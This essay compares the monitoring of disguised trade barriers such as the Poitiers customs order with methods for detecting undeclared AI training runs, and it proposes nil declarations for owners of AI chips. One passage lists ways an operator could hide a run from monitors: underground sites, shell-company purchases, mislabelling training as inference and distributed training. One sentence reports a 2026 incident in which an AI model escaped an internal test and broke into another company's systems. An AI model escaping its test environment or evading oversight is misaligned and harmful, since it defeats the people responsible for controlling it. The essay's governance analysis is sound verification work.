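# What the monitoring of disguised trade barriers suggests for detecting undeclared AI training runs

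## What is a disguised trade barrier, and what is an undeclared training run?

A disguised trade barrier is a measure that restricts imports but that the government presents as serving another purpose, such as health or safety. An undeclared training run is a computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model and is large enough that its operator must report it, but that the operator either does not report or reports as something else. Governments, international bodies and economists have looked for disguised barriers for decades, but outside monitoring of training runs has barely started, and its designers will have to take most of their methods from other fields. How much they can take from trade monitoring depends first on what there is to hide in each case.

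### From tariffs to less visible protection

A tariff is a tax on imports. It is the most visible way to protect home producers, because the government publishes the rate and foreign exporters can look up what it will cost. Governments have negotiated tariffs down since 1948, first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and since 1995 in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which absorbed the agreement. Members promise to keep the tariff on a product at or below a stated ceiling, called its "bound" rate.

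A non-tariff measure is any government rule or practice, other than a tariff, that affects trade, whether or not anyone intends it as protection. Food-safety rules, product standards, import licences, customs paperwork and subsidies all count. Most exist for honest reasons. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2012* describes a long shift in the purpose of such measures, from shielding producers towards protecting health, safety and the environment. It also describes "policy substitution", in which officials design or run a rule to keep imports out, either because they can no longer use tariffs or because they want to conceal the aim. The WTO adds that a remedy is harder to find when the problem is how officials administer a rule rather than its text.

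*Choked By Red Tape?* (Maggi, Mrázová and Neary, 2018) explains why capping tariffs can lead governments to use disguised barriers. It studies red-tape barriers, such as slow customs clearance, which cost traders money but bring the government none. Because tariffs raise revenue, a government in the model that could set any tariff would never use red tape, however hard its producers lobbied. Once a treaty caps the tariff, red tape is the only tool left. For many products, the government in the model then imposes no red tape if lobbying is weak, and enough to stop imports altogether if it is strong. A negotiated tariff cut can therefore shrink trade in some goods. Negotiators cannot simply ban red tape too, because it is hard to specify in advance and hard to verify afterwards.

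India's treatment of apples fits this theory well. In 2015, when India already charged its bound rate of 50% on apples, it decided to admit them only through the port of Nhava Sheva at Mumbai, although ports such as Chennai served large parts of the country better. The next year, the commerce minister said that several groups had asked for a higher duty, but that India could not raise it without new negotiations. Maggi and colleagues take this as a strong indication of deliberate protection. The minister was speaking of the tariff, not the port, so the remark is evidence of a motive but not an admission that the port restriction was protectionist.

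### The Poitiers order

The best-known case of this kind comes from France. In 1982 Japanese companies sold some 550,000 video recorders there, 85% of all sales according to Time magazine, and a new annual licence fee of about $65 had not reduced demand. Importers had been clearing the recorders through places such as the port of Le Havre and Charles de Gaulle airport, but in October the French government announced in its official journal that video recorders could now clear customs only at Poitiers, an inland town far from any port. Japan's delegate told the GATT Council that the notice appeared on 20 October, while Japan's later written complaint gives the date as 22 October.

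According to The Christian Science Monitor's *French barricades thrown up to ease the import inflow*, the Poitiers customs post had eight staff, and experts expected weeks of delay and a price increase of perhaps 10% per recorder. Japan complained that officials there also worked in a way that caused undue delay, a practice the order did not mention.

Its complaint, in GATT's *European Economic Communities* (1982), gives the import figures. France took in 53,013 Japanese recorders in August, or about 1,700 a day. From 22 October to 7 November it took in 14,500, about 850 a day, and from 8 to 30 November only 900, about 39 a day, which is roughly 98% below the August rate. The August figure comes from French statistics and the later ones from Japanese statistics, so the comparison is not exact, but no plausible mismatch would account for a drop of that size. Maggi and colleagues, citing a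 newspaper essay, report a fall from 100,000 clearances a month to 8,000. Total French imports for 1982 were about 665,000, which is more consistent with the August figure than with 100,000 a month.

By early March 1983 the European Commission, which negotiated for France and the other members of the European Community, had agreed with Japan on three years of limits on recorder exports. Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, lists the terms as a minimum export price and a maximum of 4.55 million recorders to the whole Community in 1983, including kits for assembly. Hansard also records a British minister telling Parliament in mid-April that France had still not abandoned the Poitiers procedure but was considering doing so.

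In the last week of April, the state-owned French company Thomson-Brandt signed a licence with the Japanese company JVC to make recorders in France. TV Digest (1983), an American trade newsletter, reported that the government immediately lifted the restriction and announced that it had played an important part in persuading JVC. About 200,000 recorders were in storage in Poitiers, and officials planned to release them over four or five months to avoid flooding the market.

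The boast should be discounted somewhat, because Thomson had fallen out with Philips, its expected European partner, and the trade press already expected it to assemble JVC's type of recorder. Still, the sequence suggests that France was using the customs post as a bargaining chip, since it had not lifted the restriction in return for a quota but did so in return for a factory.

Poitiers was a thin disguise, since French trade officials openly told The Christian Science Monitor that the aim was to curb the trade deficit. Other uses of the same device are much harder to interpret. Global Trade Alert, a project that catalogues government trade measures, now has a separate category for "port restrictions". *A Refreshed Taxonomy to Monitor Non-Tariff Measures* (Sancho, 2026) illustrates the category with a country that sends all imports of live animals through one customs office. That office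 may have a veterinary inspection point, which would be a good reason for the restriction.

### Who objected, and who ruled

The WTO Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff in Geneva, supports the members' committees and compiles information. It does not police members or rule on whether they have broken trade rules. A legal case begins only when one member government complains about another.

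The GATT already worked this way in 1982. Japan raised Poitiers at the Council meeting of 2 November, under "Other Business", and the Council "took note". In December Japan formally requested consultations, citing the GATT's rules against import quotas and needless customs formalities. The *EEC* entry in the WTO's records of old disputes lists the outcome as "Consultations held", with no ruling. The European Commission, which had legal powers over France, opened its own proceedings, but the restriction lasted until the licence deal. When a member of the British Parliament proposed copying the scheme at the port of Grimsby, the trade minister replied, in Hansard, that this would "almost certainly not be compatible with our international obligations".

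Today's system gives governments more ways to make such measures public. In a notification, a government formally declares one of its own measures to the WTO. In a counter-notification, a government declares a measure that another government failed to declare. A specific trade concern, such as the one about India's apple rule, is a complaint or question that a member raises in a WTO committee without starting a legal case. All three depend on governments choosing to act, and members have been inconsistent in declaring their own measures.

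### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces the model by adjusting those parameters on data. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference. Both run on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators house thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used type) that would have the same computing power.

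The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total follows from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × running time

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of top speed perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Five thousand would take about 58 days. To estimate the size of a run, a monitor therefore needs to know how long the chips ran and how intensively they were used, as well as how many there were.

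A declaration threshold is the amount of computation above which an operator must report a training run or model. Some AI laws already contain one. Computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but an operator can estimate it before the run begins, while the model's abilities become clear only later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP, which newer models have since passed.

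To explain why governments would want to know about large runs, Wasil and colleagues point to misuse, autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over very capable systems. They also argue that a race between countries leaves too little time to develop safeguards. A government that considers slowing down will want to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning signs that appear before a cheater has gained a meaningful advantage and that make cheating very likely to be detected. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise hold that the political prospects of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they think states could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious spending on verification hardware.

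### Existence, purpose and size

Someone who evades a rule can conceal that an activity exists, what it is for, or how large it is. Trade barriers mostly conceal purpose. The rule itself is hard to hide from importers, because officials must apply it to them to keep imports out. The delays at Poitiers, for example, depended on drivers knowing to take the recorders there. The effect is also hard to hide, because the exporting country keeps its own records. Japan measured the collapse in October and November with its own statistics, without waiting for French ones.

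The reason for a measure leaves no such record. Maggi and colleagues concede that slow clearance can also come from poor technology or a shortage of resources, and they know of no systematic study of how much red tape is deliberate. Subsidies are the main exception to this pattern. A government can pay a domestic producer without telling anyone abroad, so the subsidy's existence and amount can also stay hidden.

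The operator of a training run can hide its site, its purpose and its size. The run needs no foreigner's cooperation and turns nobody away at a border, so there is no equivalent of the angry importer. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an evader could hide a site by building underground, pumping the waste heat into a large body of water, or buying the hardware through shell companies. In a known data centre, the operator can hide the purpose by reporting a training run as inference. The operator can hide the size by understating the running time, or by using distributed training, in which several sites joined by a network carry out one training run, so that each site looks smaller than the whole. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements of energy use may catch only large violations.

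Someone hiding a training run faces physical limits that a customs ministry disguising a trade barrier does not. A bigger run needs more chips or more time, and every chip in use draws power and gives off heat. A site should therefore become harder to hide as it grows, but falsely describing the work inside requires no extra construction or cooling.

### Why compare with trade at all

Writers on AI verification usually take arms control as their model, especially for nuclear and chemical weapons. Wasil and colleagues cite the START treaties between the United States and Russia, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of satellite imagery to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities. They also draw on other fields, such as American securities law, which rewards whistleblowers. But even when they propose searching customs data for unusual chip movements, their precedent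 is an American programme that checks on exported arms.

Arms control is the obvious model for finding a hidden site, but it is less helpful for working out what a known site is used for. Nuclear inspectors do face that problem, since an enrichment plant can supply a reactor or a bomb, but they can measure how far the operator has enriched the material. Trade monitors have no equivalent test. They have to infer from the wording, timing and effects of thousands of trade measures, most of them lawful, which ones are protectionist. A monitor of known data centres would be in a similar position, looking for perhaps one forbidden training run among a great deal of ordinary commercial computing.

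Neither literature draws this comparison, so we infer it from both. It also raises the problem of false alarms, which can be easy to forget in a search for secret sites. A test's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. If 1,000 data centres do only permitted work and the rate is 5%, the test will wrongly flag about 50 of them, however good it is at detecting violations.

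## How much is declared when the law asks for it?

The easiest way to find out about a hidden activity is to require people to report it, and a system for monitoring training runs would probably start there. Trade offers thirty years of evidence on how well this works, because WTO members have had a legal duty since 1995 to declare many of their own trade measures.

### What governments must declare

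*WTO Reform* (Hoda, 2023) sorts notification requirements by timing. Governments must file some notifications on a fixed schedule, such as the twice-yearly reports on anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold unusually cheaply. They file others only once, such as the text of their anti-dumping laws. They file the rest whenever they take a particular step, such as proposing a food-safety rule where no international standard exists.

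Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994), each member must declare every "specific" subsidy, meaning one that favours particular companies, industries or regions. The WTO's *Technical Cooperation Handbook on Notification Requirements* (1996) exempts support that is open to everyone, such as general infrastructure, but points to an older GATT duty to declare any subsidy that affects trade. Members at first filed full declarations every three years and now file them every two.

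A WTO member with nothing to declare must still file a "nil" notification, which *WTO members' notification obligations over time* (Valencia, 2024) describes as the filing of a member that believes it has no meaningful subsidies to report. Governments must also report on countervailing duties (extra tariffs that offset a foreign subsidy) twice a year, even if they have imposed none. A member with no law allowing such duties can say so once and then stop reporting until something changes. If every member with nothing to report files a nil notification, a missing notification means that a member has broken the rule.

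### The filing record

So many members break the notification rule that a missing notification means very little. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) reports that by 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the last deadline, 73 members had filed their 2025 subsidy notifications and 93 had not. The submission rate, including nil notifications, has fallen from 77% for the 1995 cycle to 44% for 2025.

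Some of that fall may be due to late notifications, which have had more time to arrive for earlier cycles. At the same meeting the committee was still reviewing overdue notifications from those cycles, including ones from India and Peru, so the 2025 rate will probably rise. The committee's chair nevertheless treated the decline as a serious problem.

Compliance is better overall than it is for subsidies. By the WTO's count, the submission rate across all agreements on goods was 78.7% at the end of 2025. Notifications that take little effort probably raise this average. Hoda found, for instance, that every major trading nation he examined had filed its laws on anti-dumping, countervailing duties and import licensing, which it had to do only once.

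In 2025 members also notified a record 5,206 technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about a product's characteristics. The record may reflect better reporting or simply more regulation. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it, because nobody knows how many draft rules governments should have notified. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) announces a new annual report on submission rates and timeliness, covering 92 notification requirements. The report should make it easier to track notifications that are due on a schedule, but it cannot show how many of the others governments should have submitted.

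### Why governments do not file

Developing countries mostly blame a lack of capacity, citing high staff turnover, poor coordination between ministries and long forms. The form for import restrictions is nine pages long, and the questionnaire on import licensing dates from 1971. Hoda largely accepts this explanation. He considers the record of the top 50 or so trading nations "reasonably satisfactory" and says the poorest countries and small island states fall short.

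His own tables show that capacity is only part of the explanation. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States all did poorly on import licensing, as did Norway and Switzerland. Indonesia and South Africa went for long periods without filing anything on import quotas and similar restrictions, and Russia did the same on state trading companies. All of these governments could have filled in the forms. Offers of help have not solved the problem either. The WTO reports that the Secretariat invited 33 developing members to a November 2026 round of drafting assistance, and only nine had accepted by the end of October. A very small ministry may struggle even to take up such an offer, but it seems at least as likely that governments treat filing as a low priority.

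A second possible explanation is fear of self-incrimination, though the filing record suggests it is not the main one. A subsidy notification gives other governments' lawyers a list of programmes to examine. The subsidies agreement provides that notifying a measure does not prejudge whether it is legal, but a rival can still use the information. The largest economies have the most to lose in a dispute, yet nearly all of them file.

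Fear could still affect what governments include in their notifications. A government can submit a long notification on time and leave out the one programme that would cause trouble. The WTO handbook treats failing to notify a programme and failing to submit anything as separate lapses. The 44% figure reflects only whether members submitted something, so it doesn't measure how much governments deliberately leave out.

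The third explanation is that members face little consequence for not filing. Another member may raise the matter in committee or start a dispute, as the handbook notes, but there is no automatic penalty. In 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan and several others proposed automatic penalties. From the second year after a missed deadline, a member would have paid a supplement to the WTO budget and lost the right to chair WTO bodies. A year later it would have become an "inactive member" and spoken last in meetings. Developing countries objected strongly, and Hoda records that the sponsors withdrew all the penalties over twelve revisions.

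So nobody knows whether penalties would have worked. Their absence cannot explain the decline by itself, because there was no penalty in 1995 either, when the rate was 77%, but it may explain why nothing has reversed it.

For a monitor, the mixture of reasons matters more than any one of them. How much a missing notification reveals depends on a simple ratio:

odds of concealment after silence = odds before × (silence rate among concealers ÷ silence rate among the honest)

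Suppose that 10% of members are concealing a harmful subsidy. If concealers and honest members both fail to file a notification 56% of the time, which is the overall rate for 2025, a missing notification leaves the probability that a member is concealing a subsidy at 10%. If most of the members that don't file are poor countries with little money for subsidies, a missing notification slightly lowers that probability. A filed notification doesn't prove innocence, since it may be incomplete.

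### A rule that courts will not enforce

The European Union attaches a penalty to one kind of undeclared measure. *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) requires a member state to send any draft technical regulation to the European Commission, which passes it to the other member states, and then to wait three months before adopting it. For rules on products, the wait grows to six months if the Commission or another state formally objects that the draft may obstruct trade, and to twelve if the Commission announces its own legislation on the subject. There is an exception for urgent threats to health or safety.

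The directive does not specify what happens to a regulation that a state never notified. The European Court of Justice answered that question in *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), a case about an earlier version of the directive. Belgium had not notified a 1991 decree that required official approval for burglar alarms. CIA Security, an alarm company, sued two competitors for claiming that its product did not meet Belgian rules. The competitors asked the court in Liège to stop CIA Security from trading, partly because it was selling an unapproved alarm. The Liège court asked the European court whether it had to apply the decree.

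The European court held that the decree was a technical regulation because it set out tests that an alarm had to pass, so Belgium should have notified it. The court also found the duty to notify precise enough for a private company to rely on in a national court. It reasoned that notification was meant to let others stop a trade barrier before it took effect, and that this control would work better if an unnotified regulation had no force. The Liège court therefore had to ignore the decree.

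Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had argued that the directive concerned only relations between governments and the Commission, and that it mentioned no such penalty. The court replied that the directive did not need to mention one. In a 1989 case, the court had let an unnotified waste rule stand, but it explained that governments in that case only had to keep the Commission informed, whereas here they also had to wait for a response. The court answered the objection that striking out safety rules could leave a dangerous gap by saying that a government could use the urgent procedure.

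Four years later, in *Unilever Italia* (2000), the European Court of Justice extended the penalty to a state that notified but did not wait. Italy had sent the Commission a draft law on olive oil labels only after the Commission heard of it and asked, and then adopted the law during the waiting period. Central Food refused to pay Unilever for a delivery of olive oil because the labels did not comply with the new law. The court held that the Italian judge had to disregard the law, even in a contract dispute between private companies.

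The European Commission's *Case law relating to Directive (EU) 2015/1535* sets out the limits of the penalty. Only the technical provisions of a law lose their force, and a company cannot claim damages for the failure to notify. In a 1998 case, the court let prosecutors use results from a breath-testing device against a drunk driver although the Netherlands had never notified its rules for the device. Excluding the results would have done nothing for trade. A government can also repair its mistake, as Belgium did when it notified a replacement for the alarm decree in 1993 and adopted it the next year in almost identical form.

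Even so, the European rule gives governments an incentive to notify the Commission of technical regulations rather than hide them, because they risk losing the ability to enforce any they hide. It also gives any company facing an inconvenient regulation a reason to check whether the state notified it.

### Why the penalty does not work on a model

We can find no equivalent penalty for an undeclared training run. A technical regulation has an effect only if officials and courts apply it, so when the Belgian court ignored the alarm decree, CIA Security was back where it would have been if Belgium had never issued it. But a trained model is a file of numbers that will run on any suitable computer, so its owner can still use it even if a judge declares it unlawful.

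Lawmakers could make some uses of an undeclared model legally worthless, for instance by barring its sale or letting customers refuse to pay for it. That would hurt a company whose business depends on selling access, if the authorities knew about the run. It would do little against a company that keeps the model for its own research, and nothing against a government that trained one for its armed forces. A penalty for those owners has to rest on something other than the model's legal status.

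Trade has the same gap, since delays at a customs post harm importers while their goods sit in a warehouse, and a later ruling cannot restore their lost sales. The unenforceability rule works well for written regulations because they depend on the legal system that imposes the penalty.

### What AI laws ask developers to declare

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to declare. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show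 that the model meets the threshold. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes the estimated computation and how it was calculated.

The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that a provider may have to give notice before training ends if it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that developers know roughly how big a large run will be because they plan it and allocate the computing power in advance.

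However, the duty applies to models, not to training runs. The Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap. It cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and argues that whether the Act's duties applied to that model is open to interpretation. A developer that trains a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP and never releases it can therefore argue that it had nothing to declare.

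A provider that does notify the Commission can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a provider doesn't notify and the Commission finds out, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk. An expert panel can also alert the Commission to models it may have missed. Under *CIA Security*, an undeclared regulation loses its force. Designation has almost the opposite effect, because it imposes duties that should already have applied. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would at least let outsiders notice if one was missing. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

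California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later retraining as well as the original run. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to reach it. The law applies as soon as a developer begins training a model of that size, but it does not require the developer to report the run. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Huxiu likewise concludes that the main disclosure duties still depend on release. The internal-use summaries could reveal that an unreleased model exists, but only after the developer has trained it.

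New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, replacing a test based on computing spending with the same $500 million revenue test. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but they will not have to announce that a training run has started. According to Huxiu, Illinois has gone a little further by making a model's development, as well as its release, a trigger for regulation.

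Some evidence already exists on how AI companies respond to a duty to declare. The AI Act separately requires providers to publish a summary of the data they used for training. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, found that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not have owed a second summary. AIAL could not tell from outside whether it was, and a missing subsidy notification creates the same difficulty.

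### Nil declarations for chip owners

The EU, California and New York laws do not require a company to state that it has *not* carried out a large training run. A rule modelled on the WTO's nil notification could add this requirement, although applying the idea to AI is our own suggestion. Every owner of more than a certain number of AI chips would report at regular intervals, either listing its training runs above the declaration threshold or stating that there were none.

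An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so an owner needs about 800 of them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, or 8,000 to reach 10²⁶. Those numbers give a rough cut-off, and only owners near or above them would have to file. The cut-off would need to be lower if several owners could pool their chips in one distributed training run, and owners would have to report any pooling on the form.

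The first benefit is that a missing declaration would become evidence of concealment. Missing WTO filings are hard to interpret because some governments lack the capacity to file. That problem would mostly disappear, since an owner of thousands of expensive chips has the resources to file. Suppose again that 10% of owners are concealing something. If 5% of honest owners and 50% of concealers fail to file, a missing declaration raises the probability of concealment from 10% to about 53%. At the WTO's filing rates, it would stay at 10%.

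Owners hiding a run would soon learn to file false nil returns instead. That would still help a monitor somewhat, because a false nil return is a specific, dated statement that someone is responsible for. An inspector can compare it with the site's electricity use, and a prosecutor need not prove that the owner knew about a duty to report. An employee who knows about the run also has a clear lie to expose.

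The WTO lets members with no countervailing-duty law declare this once and then stop. Chip owners should not get the same concession. A government would have to pass a law before its answer changed, but a data centre that ran only permitted inference in March could start training on the same chips in April. Each nil declaration would therefore have to cover a short, stated period. Cloud companies do not always know what customers do with the chips they rent, so those customers would have to sign a nil declaration as well.

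The scheme also depends on knowing who owns the chips. The WTO can name the 93 governments that did not file because it has a complete list of its members. No such list exists of AI chip owners, and an owner who bought chips through a shell company would never receive the form.

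## Who finds what was not declared?

A signed nil declaration is useful to a monitor only if somebody can find out when it is false. In trade, governments and companies learn about undeclared measures through five channels: a search by the WTO Secretariat, a search by an independent project, complaints in WTO committees, counter-notifications, and an online complaint form for traders in Africa.

### The Secretariat's search

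The Trade Monitoring Exercise is the WTO's ongoing record of its members' trade measures, including those that no government has reported to it. It began during the financial crisis. In November 2008 the G20, a group of large economies, promised not to raise new trade barriers, and in April 2009 its leaders asked the WTO to monitor compliance and report publicly.

According to the WTO's note on its method, the Director-General writes to all members each March and September to ask what measures they have taken. The Secretariat also searches for measures itself, using notifications, government websites, the portals of other international organizations and Global Trade Alert. It then asks the government concerned to confirm each entry, even one that government supplied, and the government can correct the description. If a government does not confirm an entry but the source is reliable, the Secretariat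 still publishes it, includes it in the totals and marks it "not confirmed by the Member/Observer" in the public database.

The label lets the Secretariat record a measure even when the government ignores its letter, without accusing that government of hiding anything. Many governments do ignore the letter. The WTO's *Overview of Developments in the International Trading Environment* (2025) lists answers from 71 members, or 42.8% of the membership, though they account for about three-quarters of world imports.

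In its newest edition, the WTO (2026) counted 1,048 new measures in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,229 in all of 2025. It classed 333 of the 1,048 as "restrictive and other non-facilitating". Import measures of that type introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3% of world imports, the highest share since monitoring began.

These figures leave out the areas where a government is most likely to disguise a barrier. The Secretariat does not classify or count health rules and technical regulations, so a food-safety rule written to keep out foreign beef would not be among the 333. In 2017 it also stopped publishing its lists of "general economic support measures", such as state aid, cheap loans and tax breaks, because too few members were submitting or checking entries. The WTO explains that publishing the lists would have meant "unbalanced and non-credible reporting". Silence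 from enough governments therefore removed the whole category, even though a government could not remove a single entry by staying silent. The 2025 edition still discusses support measures in general terms, but the WTO acknowledges that outside sources cover them more fully.

The wording has become more cautious too. Measures that the 2024 edition called "trade-restrictive" became "other trade and trade-related measures" in 2025, a phrase the Secretariat had already used as an annex title. The WTO explains that only some of these measures directly restrict trade and that others have ambiguous effects. It adds that some delegations wanted readers to consider the context, such as retaliation against another country. It also says that it does not assess the motive for any measure. In November 2026 the WTO put "trade-restrictive" back into a headline, but the text below mostly used the longer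 phrase about "non-facilitating" measures. The name does not affect what the Secretariat finds, but the governments it monitors clearly have some influence over how it describes its findings.

### Global Trade Alert

Global Trade Alert does a similar search without asking governments to approve the results. According to its *About Us* page, a Swiss non-profit runs the project, which began in June 2009 out of fear that the financial crisis would revive the protectionism of the 1930s. Its staff follow announcements about goods, services, foreign investment and labour in more than 60 markets. An expert reviews each new measure and links it to the official source so that readers can check the details.

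Because Global Trade Alert is independent, no government has to verify its entries, so governments cannot leave a category empty by refusing to take part. One of its databases records subsidies to individual companies, a kind of measure the WTO no longer lists. However, the WTO uses Global Trade Alert for its own reports, so a measure that appears in both may have been discovered only once.

The method makes a government that publishes every grant look more protectionist than one that publishes none, and a simple count gives a small grant to one factory the same weight as a national tariff. A list of 60 or so markets also leaves out many of the WTO's smaller members. In the WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026), the G20 account for 206 of the 333 restrictive and similar measures from early 2026, so economies outside the group introduced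 the other 127.

The most serious limit is that both this search and the Secretariat's start from published sources, so neither is likely to find an instruction that a minister gave customs officers by telephone.

### Complaints in committee

Exporters find out about such instructions when their goods stop moving. If they persuade their government to act, it can raise a specific trade concern. In the committee on technical regulations, it must put the matter on the agenda at least 20 days before the meeting. Each concern gets a number so that members can follow it across meetings. Members may only ask for an explanation or a translation, or they may accuse a government of restricting trade more than necessary.

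*The role of WTO Committees through the lens of Specific Trade Concerns*, a 2020 paper by WTO researchers Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, analyses 555 concerns that members raised about technical regulations between 1995 and early 2018. In 46% of cases, the government had notified the measure as a draft, as the rules require. In 22%, it had notified the measure only after adopting it, and in 32%, or roughly 180 cases, it had not notified it at all. A complaint about an unnotified measure works as "a sort of reverse notification", because other members might not otherwise have heard of the measure.

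Their examples show how the information reaches Geneva. In 2011 the South Korean tax service ordered whisky companies to put a radio tag on every bottle, and the United States asked Korea to notify the order. Malaysia's health ministry required hologram stickers on medicines without notifying the rule, and American drug companies and officials took the matter up with Malaysia before the United States raised it in committee. China notified rules on wireless network equipment on 31 January 2006, one day before they took effect. Anyone selling these products had to change the bottle, the packet or the device, so the industry was bound to learn of the rules.

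The share of complaints that concern declared measures varies from year to year. The WTO's *Twenty-First Annual Review of the Implementation and Operation of the TBT Agreement* (2016) puts it at 49% for 2015, against a long-run average of 68%. That gap amounts to only about seven complaints, because the WTO's chart of the share counts only new complaints, and there were 37 that year. The figures from Cassehgari Posada and colleagues, which run to 2017, also work out to 68%, but two extra years could hardly change an average covering two decades.

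More recent WTO summaries give the number of concerns but not this share. By the WTO's count, members discussed 201 concerns about technical regulations in the year to mid-October 2025. They discussed 79 at a single meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

The 49% and 68% figures cover only regulations that somebody complained about, so they do not estimate what share of all regulations governments declare. The committee record also omits complaints that governments settle in private. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues cite research showing that the European Union took only about 20% of its comments on other members' notifications to the committee. Raising a concern does not guarantee that it will be resolved. According to the WTO, members have reported 35% of 241 concerns in the Council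 for Trade in Goods as fully or partly resolved.

### Counter-notifications and traders' complaints

A government can go further and declare a rival's measure itself. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, it must first raise the undeclared subsidy with the government responsible. If that government does not promptly declare it, the complaining government can report it to the subsidies committee. The United States did this in October 2011 for nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones. Companies usually need written rules to apply for a subsidy, so a rival with enough translators can find many of these programmes.

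In May 2018 the United States made the first counter-notification on farm support, about the prices India guarantees to wheat and rice growers. India had declared this support, but the United States calculated that it was worth more than 60% of the value of wheat production and more than 70% for rice, when India's limit was 10%. Much of the gap between the two countries' figures came from a disagreement over method, including whether to count the whole eligible crop or only the part the government bought. An AI monitor would face similar disputes if an operator declared a run but put its size just below the threshold.

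Counter-notifications are rare, probably because one government does the work and every other exporter shares the benefit. A government that lists its rivals' undeclared subsidies can also expect them to list its own.

The African Continental Free Trade Area lets traders complain without first persuading their government to take up the case. A company or lorry driver can use its website to report an obstacle, such as an unexplained fee or a long delay at a border post, and officials in the countries concerned then have to look into it. These reports can reveal obstacles that exist only in how border officials behave, which neither the Secretariat nor Global Trade Alert would find in a government gazette. But a trader who meets the same customs officers every week may decide that a complaint isn't worth the trouble.

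### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named two ways of supervising an organization in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), written in response to the charge that the United States Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and steps in when it receives complaints.

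McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. A patrol spends much of its time examining harmless decisions and still misses many harmful ones. An alarm leaves the work of searching to people who have a reason to do it.

The Secretariat and Global Trade Alert run patrols, searching for barriers themselves. Specific trade concerns, counter-notifications and the African form are alarms, which affected parties raise. Trade monitoring relies on these alarms to find most of what governments do not publish. At Poitiers, for example, a monitor who read only the published order would not have known how slowly the customs staff were working, but Japan's exporters knew.

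Alarms also leave gaps, because someone must have enough at stake to raise one. By the end of 2015, according to the WTO, the European Union had taken part in 224 concerns about technical regulations. In those 21 years, nobody had raised a concern about a measure by any of the least-developed countries, a group that then included 34 WTO members. This was probably because no large exporter was losing enough money in those markets to complain, rather than because all of the countries' regulations were harmless.

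### Who would raise the alarm about a training run?

Exporters are well placed to report a disguised trade barrier because they are harmed by it and know about it. The people a secret training run could harm don't know about it, at least until the operator uses or sells the model. This comparison is our own inference, but it explains much of why undeclared runs are hard to find.

A secret training run may harm several groups. The developer may copy authors' books into the training data. Neighbours of the data centre may pay more for electricity, and smaller companies may be unable to buy chips. A rival developer that keeps to the agreed limit falls behind one that does not. The public faces whatever risk led governments to set the limit. None of these groups can easily trace the harm to an undeclared run, since ordinary data centres also use electricity and chips, and authors cannot see the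 training data.

The people who know about an undeclared training run mostly earn money from it. They include the developer's staff, the company that sold the chips, the cloud company that rented them out and the contractors who built the site. An exporter blocked by a trade barrier needs no encouragement to complain, but a monitor of training runs would have to reward these people for speaking or require them to.

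### Three catalogues of methods

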